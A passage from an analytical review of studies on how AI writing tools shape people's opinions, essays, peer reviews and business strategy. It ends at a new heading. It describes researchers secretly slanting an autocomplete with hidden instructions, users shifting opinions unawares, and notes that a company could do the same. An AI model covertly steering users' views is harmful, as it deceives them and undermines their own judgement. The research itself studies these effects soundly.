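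In both experiments, people who wrote with the slanted autocomplete ended up closer to its position than people who wrote unaided, by almost half a point on a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), where 3 meant "not sure". That average could mean that slightly fewer than half the participants moved one step and the rest didn't move, or that a smaller number moved further. In the second experiment, the unaided group's opinions had not shifted from weeks before, so writing an essay was not enough to produce the change.

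### Why suggestions had more effect than a list

Imagine a participant with mixed feelings about standardised tests. She begins a sentence, and the autocomplete finishes it with the claim that tests let talented pupils from poor schools prove themselves. She accepts the suggestion, adds an example from her own school and later rates testing more favourably than she would have before.

She may have met a new argument and found it convincing. Or she may have looked at what she had written and concluded that she must be in favour of tests. According to self-perception theory, people with weak attitudes do this because they infer their opinions partly from their own behaviour. Cognitive dissonance is a related explanation, in which she felt uncomfortable about writing something she didn't quite believe and changed her opinion to match. Or she may have spent so long on the case for testing that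 it came to mind first when she reached the survey, an effect called biased scanning.

If the arguments alone had caused the shift, the group that read them in a list should have shifted as much as the group that received them as suggestions. The list had a weaker effect, and Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that part of the autocomplete's influence comes from leading people to include slanted views in their own writing.

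That is plausible, but the two groups differed in other ways. One group saw the list once, before they started, while the other saw suggestions repeatedly, when they were looking for something to say, and each suggestion continued the writer's own sentence. Repetition, timing and relevance could all make an argument more persuasive or easier to recall, even if adding it to the essay had no effect. A stricter comparison would show people the same suggestions at the same moments but prevent them from accepting any.

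The design also cannot separate self-perception, dissonance and easier recall, since all three predict that writing with the arguments will have more effect than reading them. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify one mechanism. Jakesch and colleagues had given a different reason to doubt that new information persuaded participants. They reasoned that good arguments should win people over gradually, but participants' posts were slanted from the first sentence. However, a suggestion can slant a writer's first sentence before she has changed her mind, so the early slant is weak evidence of how her opinion changed.

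Research on writing without AI gives some support to the idea that writing itself can change opinions. *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance* reports that students in 39 laboratories who wrote essays against their own views had different attitudes afterwards from students who wrote a neutral essay. But it made no difference whether they had a choice about writing the essay. Dissonance theory predicts that it should, because someone who was told what to write has an excuse for having written it. Sleegers, one of the researchers, still saw the shift as support for the core of the theory, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*. The students knew they were arguing against their own views, whereas people using autocomplete generally thought they were giving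 their own opinion.

### Influence on people who accepted nothing

About 30 per cent of the people who had the autocomplete in the testing experiment accepted none of the suggested words, yet their attitudes shifted too. The researchers did not randomly choose who would accept suggestions, so the people who refused them may have differed from the unaided group to begin with. In the 2023 experiment, participants who disagreed with the model accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true in the testing experiment, the people who accepted nothing would have included more opponents of testing, and comparing them with the whole unaided group would understate the shift.

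In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this might happen by interviewing 19 people who had just written about social media with a slanted autocomplete, showing each a replay of their session. Many had barely begun to think when the first suggestion appeared. One complained, "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Participants often stopped asking themselves what they thought and instead asked the easier question of whether they agreed with the suggestion. One participant who had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media accepted a series of criticisms because they "weren't wrong".

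Even a rejected suggestion could influence what people wrote next. Some participants argued against it, so it still determined their subject. Others deleted it but kept thinking about the idea. They felt in control because they could delete anything, and they did decide what stayed in their text, but not which ideas the model suggested. Naaman, a co-author of all three studies, told Science News that he asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts.

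Bhat and colleagues also analysed logs from 1,291 sessions in the 2023 experiment. Participants with an assistant took about 31 per cent of their text from it but finished only about 7.5 per cent sooner, probably because they spent much of the time reading suggestions. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic, such as addiction or loneliness, made the odds of that topic appearing in a participant's post about four times as high. When the researchers counted only text that participants had typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high.

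Those two ratios could be misleading because autocomplete continues whatever the writer has started, so a person who begins a sentence about addiction will get suggestions about addiction. The comparison between groups is more reliable because the experimenters assigned the assistants at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than the unaided group, and people with the favourable one wrote more about staying connected. But people can take up a suggested topic without adopting the suggested opinion. Someone who answers a favourable suggestion with a counterargument may finish more convinced of her original view. The logs therefore help explain how suggestions affect what people write about even when they reject them, but not why those people's opinions moved towards the model's.

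### How many people noticed

About three-quarters of participants who were given the autocomplete in the 2026 experiments called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News. Most also denied that it had influenced their thinking or arguments, Dolan reports.

In the 2023 experiment, people were less likely to notice the assistant's slant when they shared it. Of those whose opinion it supported, 10 per cent said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30 per cent of those whose opinion it opposed. Only about 20 per cent of those it opposed thought it had inspired or changed their argument, compared with 34 per cent of those it supported. Both groups tended to regard the assistant as knowledgeable, and several people in the later interviews took its fluent prose as a sign of expertise.

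These answers probably overstate how unaware people were. The phrase "reasonable and balanced" combines two qualities, so someone who noticed that every suggestion favoured one side might still have agreed with the statement because each point seemed sensible. Many of those who denied being influenced may also have been right, since the average could shift by half a point even if most people's opinions stayed the same. To find out how often such denials are wrong, researchers would have to compare each person's denial with the change in that person's own answers, allowing for the small variation in opinions from one survey to the next.

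### Why the warnings may have failed

The second 2026 experiment tested whether telling people about the slant would protect them. Some participants received a warning before they started writing, and others received a similar message, which the researchers call a debrief, right after they finished. Neither significantly reduced the shift. "We told people before, and after, to be careful," Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. The messages were short and general, and a passage from the paper, quoted in Unsung's *Their attitudes about the issues still shifted*, compares them to the notice under ChatGPT's text box that it can make mistakes.

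Learning in the debrief that a biased tool had helped shape their essays apparently didn't make participants doubt their opinions. This suggests that they hadn't inferred those opinions from their essays, because the debrief should have made them doubt such an inference. But most participants believed that the tool hadn't affected them, so they may have seen no reason to reconsider.

A warning that does not significantly reduce a shift may still reduce it a little. The second experiment divided 1,097 people among at least four conditions: unaided, unwarned, warned beforehand and debriefed afterwards. Suppose each group had about 274 people and answers had a standard deviation of one point. The margin of error for the difference between any two groups would then be about 0.17 points. The experiment would probably have detected a 50% reduction in a shift of almost half a point, but it could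 easily have missed a 25% reduction.

In a different setting, a warning did roughly halve the effect. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed political topics with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some first read a paragraph explaining that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. Across two experiments, warnings reduced the change in attitudes by 48 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 37 to 60 per cent). Telling people which way the chatbot would argue added no detectable benefit. The warnings did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI, so they seem to have made people wary of the persuasion without putting them off the technology.

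The two results may differ because the warnings were worded differently. Orchinik and Rand's text described a motive and a method, which gave people something to look for. A reminder that AI can be wrong mainly prompts people to check facts, and a slanted suggestion can be factually correct. The setting may also matter. People can easily tell that a chatbot is trying to persuade them when it keeps arguing against their opinion, while autocomplete, as Naaman told Waldron, feels like "expressing my own thoughts with some aid". Nobody has yet tried the same warning in both settings, so either explanation could be right.

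Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning has to appear next to the slanted suggestion as people write. Park Hanwoo, a professor of media and communication at Yeungnam University, argues in Asia Business Daily's *AI Editing Changes Thinking Too... Warnings About Biased Writing Prove Ineffective* that the remedy should begin with how companies design the service. Even specific information may not change what people do. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that writers objected to many of the ways AI help misrepresented them, but still preferred the AI-assisted text after learning about these misrepresentations.

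### From a survey answer to a changed mind

The researchers deliberately made the slant strong, and they had to add a second instruction to stop GPT-3 from following writers' own opinions. An ordinary autocomplete may therefore reinforce a confident writer's view more often than it opposes it. Its default slant could matter more when a writer has no clear opinion for it to follow. The experiments are a better guide to what would happen if a company or political group slanted a writing tool on purpose, which the researchers did with only a few hidden sentences.

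Each participant used the tool once, and in the 2023 experiment the average post took about four minutes. Daily use could strengthen the effect or teach people to ignore the suggestions, and the interviews contain signs of both. Two participants came to trust the assistant so much that they began pressing tab without reading whole sentences, while three others found it increasingly irritating.

All the attitudes were self-reported. People who have just defended standardised testing may say they favour it to be consistent, without having changed their minds. The unrelated survey questions make it harder to guess what the researchers expect, and in 2023 only about 14 per cent of participants thought the study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions. But hiding the study's purpose doesn't remove the wish to agree with one's own essay. Naaman told Science News that a biased model would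 need to sway only 20,000 people in Pennsylvania to flip an election. That would require the shift in attitudes to last until polling day and change votes, and the experiments didn't measure either of these.

The slanted essays are at least partly substitution, since the model changed what people wrote more than what they later said they believed. The change in survey answers shows that opinions also moved during use. On present evidence this counts as a temporary shift, although nobody has shown that it fades. Jakesch and colleagues called it "likely transient" but did not survey participants again. The second 2026 experiment included an earlier survey that shows where people started, but only another survey, weeks after they had stopped using the tool, could show whether the change lasted.

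The surveys also recorded participants' opinions on policies but not the criteria behind them. The death penalty suggestion included both an answer and a constitutional reason for it. A participant who moved towards abolition may have started to give constitutional law more weight, or she may have learned a new fact that was relevant to her existing criteria. Only the first would change how she judges, and it could also affect her opinions on other issues.

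## Essays and peer reviews written with chatbots

In the autocomplete experiments, researchers deliberately slanted the assistants. Most people write with chatbots that nobody has slanted on purpose, so the model's default behaviour matters more to them. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, studied ordinary models in three settings: people writing a short essay, models editing students' essays, and researchers reviewing papers for a conference. They conclude that models alter the meaning of people's writing as well as its style, and that they have begun to change the criteria by which scientists judge research. The first conclusion has some support, but their data don't establish the second.

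### Essays about money and happiness

In the first study, 100 native English speakers in the United States wrote an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" The researchers randomly assigned 45 of them to write without AI and gave the other 55 access to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, to use however they liked. The researchers divided these 55 by how much each had used the model. The 28 light users said it had generated less than 40 per cent of their essay, which was consistent with their chat logs. The other 27 had relied on it heavily.

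A second model, GPT-4o, classified each essay's answer as yes, no or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9 per cent higher among heavy users than in the control group. This is a relative increase, so if 30 per cent of the control essays had been neutral, about 51 per cent of the heavy users' would have been. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with the result as the control group and reported struggling about as much to write it. With groups this small, however, a test would miss a real difference of half a standard deviation nearly half the time.

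The 68.9 per cent figure comes from a comparison based on how much participants chose to rely on the chatbot, although only access to it was randomised. Someone with no firm opinion about money has more reason to let a chatbot write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. Abdulhai and colleagues cite a survey in which students who struggled with writing were more likely to adopt AI text wholesale. A randomised comparison would compare all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not. If the light users were neutral as often as the control group, the increase would shrink to about 34 per cent, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of 100.

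The chat logs suggest how a model could make essays more neutral. One light user asked how money leads to happiness, and the model began by calling the relationship "complex and multifaceted". The user took arguments from the reply but still wrote that money can certainly lead to happiness. Someone who pasted in the reply would have submitted a more hedged essay.

Abdulhai and colleagues infer that the heavy users' essays didn't convey their actual opinions. The low ratings for voice make this plausible, but the questionnaire before the task covered writing habits and attitudes to AI, not views on money and happiness. The researchers therefore can't tell whether a given heavy user submitted a neutral essay they didn't agree with, which would be substitution, was undecided from the start, or became undecided while reading the model's arguments.

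### Asking a model to edit

People might avoid these problems by writing the essay themselves and asking a chatbot only to improve it. To test this, Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert commented on each draft, and the student then revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, small models that newer ones have since overtaken. They tried five instructions, ranging from fixing the grammar to expanding the essay, with and without the expert's comments.

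To measure how far each revision moved from the draft, the researchers converted every text into a list of numbers, as Jiang and colleagues did to compare chatbots' answers. They reduced each list to two numbers, used these to place the text on a map, and drew an arrow from each draft to its revision. The students' arrows were short and pointed in many directions. The models' arrows were mostly longer and pointed the same way, towards a part of the map where none of the human essays lay.

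A long arrow shows that the text changed a lot, but its conclusion may be the same. This kind of software responds to vocabulary and style as well as meaning. Adding the word "not" could reverse an essay's conclusion but hardly move the essay on the map, while rewriting a chatty essay in formal prose could move it a long way.

The wording of the instructions also matters. The instruction that the researchers labelled "minimal" told the model to "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", so the large shifts it produced are weak evidence about requests for light editing. The grammar instruction was closer to what people ask for. On its own, it produced small average shifts, between 0.010 and 0.013 on one version of the map. Adding the expert's comments roughly tripled them, to 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. Those comments also dealt with claims, evidence and reasoning,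 so the models may simply have been acting on them. Abdulhai and colleagues write in their abstract that grammar edits significantly alter meaning, but they are describing the version with comments, and someone who only asks a chatbot to fix the grammar in a letter is closer to the version without them.

A request to fix grammar can still change an essay's argument. One student had argued that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for them. Claude's grammar revision said that America was not ready "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", and would not be until it could introduce the cars efficiently and enjoy their advantages. The revision reversed the student's reason, dropped the "perhaps" and turned a doubt about the cars into a case for introducing them later. The new reason also made no sense, because benefits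 that match or exceed the drawbacks are not a reason to wait. A student might well notice this on rereading the sentence, but might not reread it if they trusted the model to change only the grammar. Abdulhai and colleagues say that models frequently changed writers' conclusions, but they support this with examples rather than a count.

The evidence about voice is firmer, because word types are easy to count. When students revised their own essays, the frequency of each part of speech typically changed by less than 5 per cent. When models made general revisions, they cut pronouns by 40 to 60 per cent and used 57 to 90 per cent more adjectives. Gemini replaced a student's joke about *Back to the Future* with a line about "futuristic fiction" becoming "a tangible reality". Personal voice was also lost in the essay trial, a quite different task, where pronouns were about half as common in the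 essays that models had largely written. Heavy users in the trial noticed the loss themselves.

### What model-written reviews praise and criticise

Abdulhai and colleagues wondered whether professionals would be more careful, so they studied peer review, in which researchers judge one another's work before publication. At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, several reviewers list each submitted paper's strengths and weaknesses and score it from 0 to 10 in steps of two. Senior researchers then decide which papers to accept. Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, classed 21 per cent of about 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated.

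Abdulhai and colleagues selected about 9,000 papers that had one review of each kind, for about 18,000 reviews in all. Since both groups of reviewers judged the same papers, differences between the papers can't explain differences between the two kinds of review. GPT-4o drew up a list of categories from the reviews and assigned each review up to three strengths and three weaknesses. The table shows the results as percentages of reviews.

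| Point raised | Human reviews | Model-written reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity, as a strength | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Clarity, as a weakness | 13.9 | 5.8 |
| Relevance, as a strength | 10.4 | 7.1 |
| Reproducibility, as a strength | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| Reproducibility, as a weakness | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Scalability, as a strength | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Scalability, as a weakness | 3.2 | 6.8 |

The largest gap is in complaints about clarity, which were 58 per cent less likely in model-written reviews than in human reviews. Praise for clarity was 32 per cent less likely. The body of the paper reverses the comparison and says that humans were 58 and 32 per cent more likely to mention clarity, which understates the difference. The largest relative change, a 136 per cent increase in praise for reproducibility, amounts to 2.5 extra reviews in every hundred.

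One possible reason for the gap is that a model can extract the content of a badly written paper without the effort that would annoy a human reader. Another is the limit of three labels, which means that a review listing clarity fourth among a paper's weaknesses gets no label for it. Model-written reviews also tend to be longer. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) found that reviews from the same conference averaged 507 words if Pangram flagged them as fully AI-generated and 424 words otherwise. Some of the gap could therefore lie in how prominently reviews mention clarity, rather than whether they mention it.

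### Who chose the score?

The paper is inconsistent about scores. According to the abstract, model-written reviews gave scores a full point higher on average, but the body reports averages of 4.43 and 4.13. The difference is 0.30 points, or 7 per cent, not the 10 per cent stated in the text. Because scores go up in steps of two, a difference of 0.30 would result if 15 per cent of reviewers had chosen the next score up.

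This gap is surprisingly small given how highly some models score papers. Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 papers from the conference, with instructions to keep "incredibly high standards". The models' average scores were 7.3 and 6.1, while the human reviewers' average was 4.3. If the people who submitted AI-generated reviews had also copied the model's score, their average would probably have been well above 4.43.

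Many of these reviewers may have chosen the score themselves and had the chatbot supply the reasons. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,486 people who had reviewed papers or overseen reviews for another large conference, ICML 2026. Asked about inappropriate uses they had experienced, seen or heard of, some mentioned using a model to justify a recommendation the reviewer had already settled on. Such a reviewer decides the verdict and lets the chatbot choose the criteria, while someone who asks a chatbot which of two letters is more honest does the opposite. But the low scores could also have come from stricter models or prompts than those Baumann and colleagues used.

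### Detector errors, labels and the choice to use a chatbot

All of these comparisons depend on software that estimates whether a person or a model wrote a review. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) tested one such detector, Pangram, which flagged more than 90 per cent of reviews that a model had written with little human input, and none that people had written alone. But it also labelled as AI-generated a notable share of reviews that people had written and a model had polished. Baumann and colleagues found 58 ICLR 2026 reviews that authors had publicly accused of being AI-written, and Pangram had flagged 50 of them. That is encouraging, although authors are most likely to accuse the obvious cases.

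Detectors' results differ most on reviews that mix human and machine work. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compares two detectors on the reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers. Pangram's detector classified 24 per cent of the reviews as AI-generated. The paper's own detector classified only 5 per cent that way, and 61 per cent as human reviews refined by a model. If the second detector is more accurate, many of the reviews labelled "model-written" in the table express a person's own judgement, though a model worded them.

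Random errors of this kind would probably make the two groups look more alike, so the real difference in criteria could be larger than the table shows. The errors would be a bigger problem if the detector responded to a style that goes with particular criteria. For example, reviewers who write in formal, formulaic English might trigger it more often and also be less inclined to criticise other people's writing. Researchers could check this by running the detector on reviews from before ChatGPT to see whether the ones it scores highest mention clarity less.

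The labels have a similar weakness, since GPT-4o may recognise a point more readily when another model has phrased it. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), a language model acting as judge rated the quality of reviews by GPT and Qwen models well above that of human ones. Those reviews may have been better, or the judge may have been biased towards their style. Identifying a review's topic is less subjective than rating its quality, but having people label a sample would show how far to trust the table.

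Comparing reviews of the same paper also doesn't control for differences between reviewers. People who let a chatbot write their review may have less time or know less about the subject, in which case their reviews would have differed even without the chatbot. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites an earlier estimate that models had altered more of the text in reviews whose writers reported lower confidence.

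Abdulhai and colleagues argue that ICLR reviewers had strong reasons to be careful, because the conference banned AI-generated reviews and senior colleagues could see who had written each one. But Baumann and colleagues list ICLR 2026 as a conference that let reviewers write with language models. If they are right, the flagged reviews include some that people wrote openly with a chatbot, and the data are weaker evidence of what reviewers do when they risk being caught.

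### Do other studies find the same criteria?

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, avoided the detector problem by generating the reviews themselves. They gave 300 ICLR 2026 papers to GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with identical instructions, then grouped the weaknesses in the human and model reviews by theme. Like Abdulhai and colleagues, they found that models and people stress different weaknesses, but the two studies disagree about which ones. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez found that missing comparisons with other methods came up more often in model reviews, and computational cost more often in human ones. Abdulhai and colleagues found the reverse, with 21 per cent of model-written reviews criticising the comparisons, against 26 per cent of human ones, and 11 per cent criticising computational efficiency,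 against 7 per cent.

The two studies sorted weaknesses differently, and the ICLR reviewers presumably used a mixture of models and prompts. Either could explain the conflict. Because the findings conflict, the table can't serve as a general list of what models value, only as a description of one set of reviews from one year.

Models also differ in how generously they score papers. In Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez's study, Gemini gave rejected papers a median score of 6, while the other two models and the human reviewers gave them a median of 4. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compares earlier and later versions of Claude Opus and Gemini on the same randomly chosen submissions. The share of papers that the model would have accepted was 52 percentage points lower with the later version of Claude and 53 points lower with the later version of Gemini. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026)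 reports that LLM-assisted reviews at ICLR gave higher scores in 2024 and 2025, and Abdulhai and colleagues found the same for 2026. However, a switch to stricter models could reverse this pattern.

Studies agree more closely that model-written reviews resemble one another, which fits the convergence among models described earlier. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) used a language model to list the separate problems each review raised and match them across reviews of the same paper. He measured the overlap between two reviews as the share of problems on the shorter list that also appeared on the longer one. At ICLR, this overlap rose from 12.0 per cent for the 2026 conference to 21.3 per cent for 2027, while the average number of new problems added by a third review fell from 6.12 to 5.46. Within the same paper, two reviews that a detector flagged as model-written overlapped 4.5 percentage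 points more than two unflagged reviews. Having a model polish or rewrite old human reviews raised their overlap by less than one percentage point, so shared style can explain only part of that gap.

When this happens, authors lose some of the benefit of getting several reviews, which is that different readers may notice different faults. The reviews may also be less useful to the people deciding which papers to accept. Baumann and colleagues looked at 8,015 papers with both human and AI-generated reviews. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper has the higher score about 82 per cent of the time in human reviews and about 71 per cent in AI-generated ones. This comparison somewhat favours the human scores, since most papers had more human reviews to average. Among papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the figures were 80 and 75 per cent.

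### Have the reviewers themselves changed?

Abdulhai and colleagues write that language models have begun to "change the very criteria that researchers use". Their data show that authors receive different criticisms when a model writes the review, which matters to those authors whatever the reviewer believes. But a reviewer who submits a model's text may still value clarity as much as before. In that case, the review substitutes the model's criteria for the reviewer's, but the reviewer's own criteria haven't shifted. To detect a shift, researchers would have to compare reviews that the same people wrote unaided before and after they began using chatbots.

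In Gusev's figures, overlap also rose between pairs of reviews that the detector did not flag, from 10.8 to 14.5 per cent in a year, which may be a sign of a wider change. Some reviewers may have taken their points from a chatbot and written them up in their own words, which a detector would miss. People who use chatbots may also have started to look for the faults that chatbots mention, even when they review without one. Gusev leaves open how much of the rise comes from undetected use.

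Kim and colleagues ran the only randomised test among these studies, at ICML 2026. One of the conference's two policies banned language models, and the other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their reviews, but not to judge the work. Of 16,877 papers whose authors accepted the looser policy, the researchers randomly moved 1,686 to the ban. The ban made almost no difference to the outcome. Under it, 27.0 per cent of papers were accepted and the average score was 3.31 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 26.5 per cent and 3.32 under the looser policy.

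The trial is good evidence that changing the rules did not change decisions much, but weaker evidence about the effect of chatbots, because many reviewers ignored the rules. Pangram classed 59 per cent of sampled reviews as human-written under the ban and 37 per cent under the looser policy, so the policy changed only about one review in five. If the policy affected scores only through those reviews, a rough calculation suggests that chatbot use could have raised a review's score by up to 0.2 points without the trial detecting it. The ICLR gap would be about 0.15 points on the same scale, so the two results are compatible. The trial did not measure which criteria the reviews were based on.

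In Kim and colleagues' survey, 15 per cent of reviewers under the looser policy admitted using a model to identify a paper's strengths or weaknesses, which the policy forbade. One respondent said they may sometimes have been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment". Most reviewers who had used a model felt no less and no more ownership of the review, and of the rest, more reported an increase than a decrease. They may have felt differently from the heavy users in the essay trial because most had used the model to polish their own text or to understand the paper.

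In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), 28 writers, nearly all from graduate creative writing programmes, competed with language models to imitate acclaimed authors. The writers then judged pairs of excerpts without knowing who had written them. They preferred the human excerpt in 83 per cent of cases when the models worked from a prompt, but preferred the AI excerpt in 62 per cent after the researchers had trained the models on each author's complete works. In interviews with 21 of the writers, some who learned that they had chosen AI writing began to doubt their idea of good writing and their ability to recognise it. Some put less weight on aesthetic quality and more on the writer's process and intention. Their doubts came from learning who had written the text, not from relying on a chatbot. The interviews can't show whether they went on to judge fiction differently.

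## Asking chatbots for business strategy

A manager who asks a chatbot what the company should do next may give no criteria for a good answer, which leaves more of the judgement to the model's defaults. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) tested those defaults in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*. They coined "trendslop" for the tendency to recommend fashionable ideas instead of reasoning from the company's own situation.

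### Seven either-or choices

The researchers gave seven leading models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, seven choices that companies often face. *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts the number of simulations at 15,000. The examples in the table use a fictional small chain of bakeries.

| Choice | What it could mean for the bakeries | Side the models favoured |
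|---|---|---|
| Differentiation or commoditisation | Sell a loaf nobody else makes, or standard loaves at the lowest price | Differentiation |
| Augmentation or automation | Buy software that helps bakers plan, or machines that replace them | Augmentation |
| Long term or short term | Spend this year's profit on a new site, or keep it to get through the winter | Long term |
| Collaboration or competition | Share delivery vans with a rival, or undercut it | Collaboration |
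| Decentralisation or centralisation | Let each shop choose its range, or have head office choose | Decentralisation |
| Incremental or radical innovation | Keep improving the recipes, or replace the shops with a subscription service | Incremental |
| Exploration or exploitation | Try selling meal kits, or earn more from the existing bread | Varied by model |

According to the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*, only the last choice clearly divided the models. ChatGPT tended to favour exploration, while others leaned towards exploitation. The researchers blame the training text, in which "augmentation", for example, has pleasant associations and "commoditisation" has unpleasant ones.

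The researchers also described different companies, such as a start-up or a conglomerate, and varied the wording from an open question to a request for pros and cons. Neither made much difference. The newsletter Weekly AI Marketing Brief reports that detailed company context shifted recommendations by about 11 per cent. If that means percentage points, a model that recommended differentiation 95 per cent of the time would still recommend it 84 per cent of the time.

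If context barely changes a model's answer, that is a fault only if the context should have changed it. A conglomerate's ownership of the bakeries, for example, doesn't show whether their customers care about price. A harder test would describe pairs of companies for which experts agree on opposite answers, and check whether the model also answers differently for each.

More specific details may have a larger effect. *Strategy Trendslop as Parasitic Spontaneous Order* reports a pilot study of 240 runs with two older models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on four of these choices. Given specific facts about an organisation, GPT-4o reversed its recommendation, and its share of direct answers rose from 72 to 98 per cent. When told to argue for the unfashionable side, a remedy that Romasanta and colleagues suggest, Claude failed to comply in 75 per cent of runs and GPT-4o in 27.5 per cent. With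 two models, four choices and three kinds of prompt, the study had only about ten runs for each combination.

Either-or questions can also produce a false preference. Columbia Business School describes research in which ChatGPT overwhelmingly favoured whichever option came first. This order effect probably doesn't explain the strategy results. In the University of Duisburg-Essen's list of the seven pairs, the favoured side comes second in five. If the prompts used the same order, a preference for the first option would have worked against the observed pattern.

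When the models did not have to choose, they often recommended both strategies, such as offering unique products and charging the lowest prices. Romasanta and colleagues warn managers against these hybrids because they lack focus. A bakery that hires specialist bakers and also tries to match supermarket prices may be unable to pay the bakers. But doing both is sometimes sensible. Most companies must earn money from existing products while they develop new ones, and a bakery can automate its slicing and still buy planning software for its bakers. Advice to do both becomes useful when it includes how much money to spend on each.

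### A supplier that competes on cost

Hejazi, at the Rotman School of Management, describes two main ways to defend a market position. One is differentiation, which Apple achieves through its brand and customer experience. The other is cost leadership, which means keeping costs low, as Walmart, Aldi and IKEA do.

A hypothetical factory makes plain steel shelf brackets and sells ten million a year to furniture companies at 50p each. Each bracket costs 48p to make, so the factory makes a profit of £200,000 a year. Its rivals spend 51p to make an equally good bracket. Buyers choose the cheapest bracket that meets their specification, and low cost is the factory's only advantage.

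The owner asks a chatbot how to strengthen the business, and it recommends differentiation through a recognisable brand, custom finishes and a design service. These cost £300,000 a year, or 3p a bracket. This raises the factory's costs to 51p a bracket, the same as its rivals', and at the old price it loses £100,000 a year. To restore its old profit it would have to charge 53p, and its buyers would go elsewhere. If the owner had instead spent £300,000 once on a press that saved 1p a bracket, the factory would have recovered the money in three years and increased its cost advantage.

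The criterion that fits this factory is whether a plan keeps its costs below its rivals'. The chatbot instead judged plans by whether they make the company stand out. The owner could easily miss the change, because everything in the answer about brackets and finishes might be accurate and specific to the factory. If the owner followed the advice while still thinking that cost matters most, that would be substitution. If they then started rejecting cost-saving proposals as unambitious, their own criterion would have shifted too.

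The chatbot could still be right. A thin margin is a good reason to look for something buyers will pay more for, and a new rival with cheaper steel could wipe out a 3p lead. But the case for differentiation depends on facts about the buyers, such as whether they would pay 4p more for next-day delivery. A good adviser would ask about those facts before recommending either strategy.

### When a uniform answer is a slant

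Romasanta and colleagues expected advice based on each company's circumstances to vary. But uniform advice could be right if most companies ought to choose the same side. Suppose 80 per cent of companies would do better by differentiating. A model that always recommends differentiation would then be right more often than a consultant who studies each company and picks the better side 75 per cent of the time. The bracket factory should still prefer the consultant, because it is among the other 20 per cent, and the model is wrong about all of them.

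Whether the default counts as a slant depends on the baseline. The models lean heavily towards differentiation compared with strategy theory, which accepts cost leadership as a sound approach, but they may not lean at all compared with newly trained managers. Levina likens them to "a freshly minted MBA or junior consultant", which suggests that such people would give much the same advice. IBTimes UK's *CEOs Around the World Are Getting the Same Generic Advice From AI* reports that some people find the advice useful because it reinforces established business principles. To tell whether the advice is good, researchers would need to know how companies fared after following it, or at least what experts would have recommended.

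Some business decisions have a much clearer baseline, so researchers can compare models with both the correct answer and human performance. Suppose a newsagent buys papers at 20p, sells them at £1 and cannot return unsold copies. Ordering one too few loses 80p of profit, and ordering one too many wastes 20p. Average profit is therefore highest when the order is large enough to meet demand on 80 per cent of days. People tend to order too few of high-margin goods like these and too many of low-margin ones. *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025) found the same errors in GPT-4, GPT-4o and a small Llama model. The models also adjusted their orders to recent demand more than people did, for example by ordering more after a busy day.

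Strategy has few tests of this kind. In *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), a published debate, Csaszar argues that AI can learn strategy only if researchers create some, such as predicting how share prices will react to companies' announcements. He also cites a study in which experienced investors rated business plans written by a language model above plans that entrepreneurs had submitted to a leading start-up accelerator. But the investors judged plans rather than the performance of real companies, and they may share the model's bias towards fashionable ideas.

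Even advice that would suit one company can fail if its competitors follow it too. If five bakeries all try to stand out with the same sourdough, none of them will. Csaszar answers a version of this objection by pointing out that everyone also had access to the internet in 1995, yet Amazon and Google gained a lasting advantage because they saw better than others what it made possible. Felin, who takes the opposing side, thinks a strategy has to come from one company's disagreement with prevailing opinion, while a model's answers reflect the whole population. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) reviews benchmarks that give Felin some support. Leading models wrote coherent strategies but struggled to respond to competitors and to find a distinctive position. A model may readily recommend differentiation but not be good at working out how a company should differ.

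### Advice with measured results

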